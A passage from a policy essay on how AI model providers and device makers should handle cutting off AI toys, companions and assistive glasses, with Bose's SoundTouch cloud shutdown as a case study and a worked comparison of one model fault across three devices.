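| Pressing children to keep playing | Stricter mode | Stories and limited conversation | Stop conversation |
| Sexual content or encouragement of self-harm in a child's toy | Immediate stop | Recorded functions | Keep access closed and refund owners |

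Before an immediate cutoff, the provider should reproduce the fault or find it in its own logs, which might take an afternoon. Otherwise a competitor could get a toy cut off with a false report. For less serious breaches, the provider can include practical help in its warning. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, for example, offers detection and reporting resources to developers Anthropic has notified about prohibited content.

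### Telling owners and allowing a goodbye

The model bill from Consumer Reports requires makers to notify owners six months before support ends and again on the day it ends. A Massachusetts Legislature bill would let makers give this notice through an app, by email or on the product's web page. Six months' notice is impossible when a provider stops a dangerous toy, but the maker could still send a message the same day. Most families would miss a notice posted only on a web page, because they have no reason to visit it until the toy fails.

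The message to owners should say whether the toy's silence is temporary, what the toy may have said and whether to switch it off. The maker can usually reach owners through its app, and the seller has order records. The provider normally has neither, but it could refuse to restore access until the maker had told owners the truth. Without that condition, a maker might describe a safety suspension as maintenance.

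If the maker stores the conversations, owners can download them after the model is gone. This would cost little and wouldn't require the device to talk. But the records may contain secrets, so the maker has to check who is requesting them. A companion's account could still be in the name of a former partner, and a second-hand buyer should not receive another child's conversations.

A farewell period would let people keep talking to a companion for a limited time, knowing when it will end. For example, an adult might get two weeks in a stricter mode, while the maker took on no new users. The provider would have to accept some risk during those weeks, so a farewell period makes sense only when the conversations aren't dangerous.

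A live farewell with an unsafe bear would give it more time to harm the child, so the bear could play a recorded goodbye instead. If the maker expects to repair the bear within a week, even a recorded goodbye would upset the child needlessly, and a message that the bear is being mended would be kinder.

### Bose SoundTouch and the release of server software

Bose's closure of the cloud service for its SoundTouch speakers shows what a solvent company can leave behind. No provider had cut Bose off, but the company said it could no longer sustain the service for speakers it had introduced in 2013 (Bose, 2026).

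Bose announced in October 2025 that it would shut down the cloud service for its SoundTouch speakers on 18 February 2026. After customers objected, it moved the date to 6 May and kept more of the app working, as What Hi-Fi?'s *Bose extends the life of its SoundTouch speakers following backlash* reports. Owners had about seven months' notice. When they opened the app after the shutdown, it updated itself to a version that works without the cloud.

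Bose's speakers can still play music over Bluetooth, AirPlay, Spotify Connect or a cable, and owners can still group them. Owners lost Alexa commands, music browsing in Bose's app, reliable use of the preset buttons and security updates. Bose let owners request their data but planned to delete usage records by 15 May, nine days after the shutdown.

Bose gave independent developers less help than its heading, "Open-source options for the community", suggests. It published documentation for the speakers' API but not the code for its cloud server. Volunteers wrote substitutes for the server. AfterTouch's *Keeping Your Speakers Alive After the Bose Cloud Shutdown* describes a program that restores presets, music browsing and stereo pairing but needs a computer that is always on. To install it, an owner puts a specially named file on a USB drive and restarts the speaker. The speaker then accepts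 full remote control without a password until the owner turns this off.

Other volunteers made the job easier with SixBack, a small USB device that restores the six preset buttons without an account or subscription. A similar accessory could help families who would never set up OpenMoxie, although it would still need access to a language model.

Toy makers could copy Bose's long notice and automatic update. Releasing server software is riskier for them, because a speaker's preset button only plays a radio station, while a self-hosted talking bear can say almost anything. A parent who rewrites the bear's instructions or changes its model could remove every protection without realising it. Remote control without a password would also be a more serious risk on a toy with a microphone in a child's bedroom.

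A maker that releases its server software should therefore include the safety filter, switched on by default, and a set of test conversations to repeat after any change of model. It could deposit a copy with an independent organisation before selling the toy, in case it goes bankrupt and has nobody left to prepare a release. Some makers would object because the code contains trade secrets or parts that belong to other companies.

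The right time to release the software depends on why the service is ending. If the maker is bankrupt, owners need it before the server closes. After a safety cutoff, the maker should fix the filter before releasing it. Otherwise, parents could open their own accounts with the provider and get the same dangerous bear back.

### The same fault in three devices

Suppose a model has a fault that makes it answer an innocent word with a detailed sexual description. One maker uses the model in a teddy bear, another in a companion for adults, and a third in glasses that read text and describe surroundings to a blind person.

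The provider should stop the bear's conversations at once. The child keeps the recorded stories, and the parents get a message explaining what happened. Conversation can return when the bear passes long tests with a new filter. If that takes more than a few weeks, the family should get a refund.

An adult may find the same description unwelcome, or may have wanted it. Suddenly cutting off the companion could do more harm than the description, particularly to an isolated person who talks to it every day. The provider could filter explicit replies, explain why and give the maker a month to fix the problem. The filter should change the companion's manner as little as possible, since Replika's users grieved when their companions turned cold. If the maker can't fix the problem, its users should get a farewell period and a copy of their conversations. The provider should immediately cut off any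 account that appears to belong to a child, as with the bear.

An explicit remark from the glasses while they read a letter would embarrass the blind user, especially at work, but losing the glasses could mean being unable to read a medicine label or find the right railway platform. The provider should switch off open conversation but keep reading and description running while the maker tests a replacement. If those functions also have to stop, the user needs another aid immediately. Text-reading software on a phone might be enough for printed labels, and Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, could help with the rest. A few weeks with both the old aid and the new one would help this user more than a farewell.

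A different fault could reverse the order. If the model sometimes misread numbers, the bear might tell a child that there are seven planets, and a warning to its maker would be enough. But the glasses might read a dose of 5 milligrams as 50, so their maker should disable the reading of medicine labels that day and tell every user why, while still letting wearers use the glasses to find the platform.
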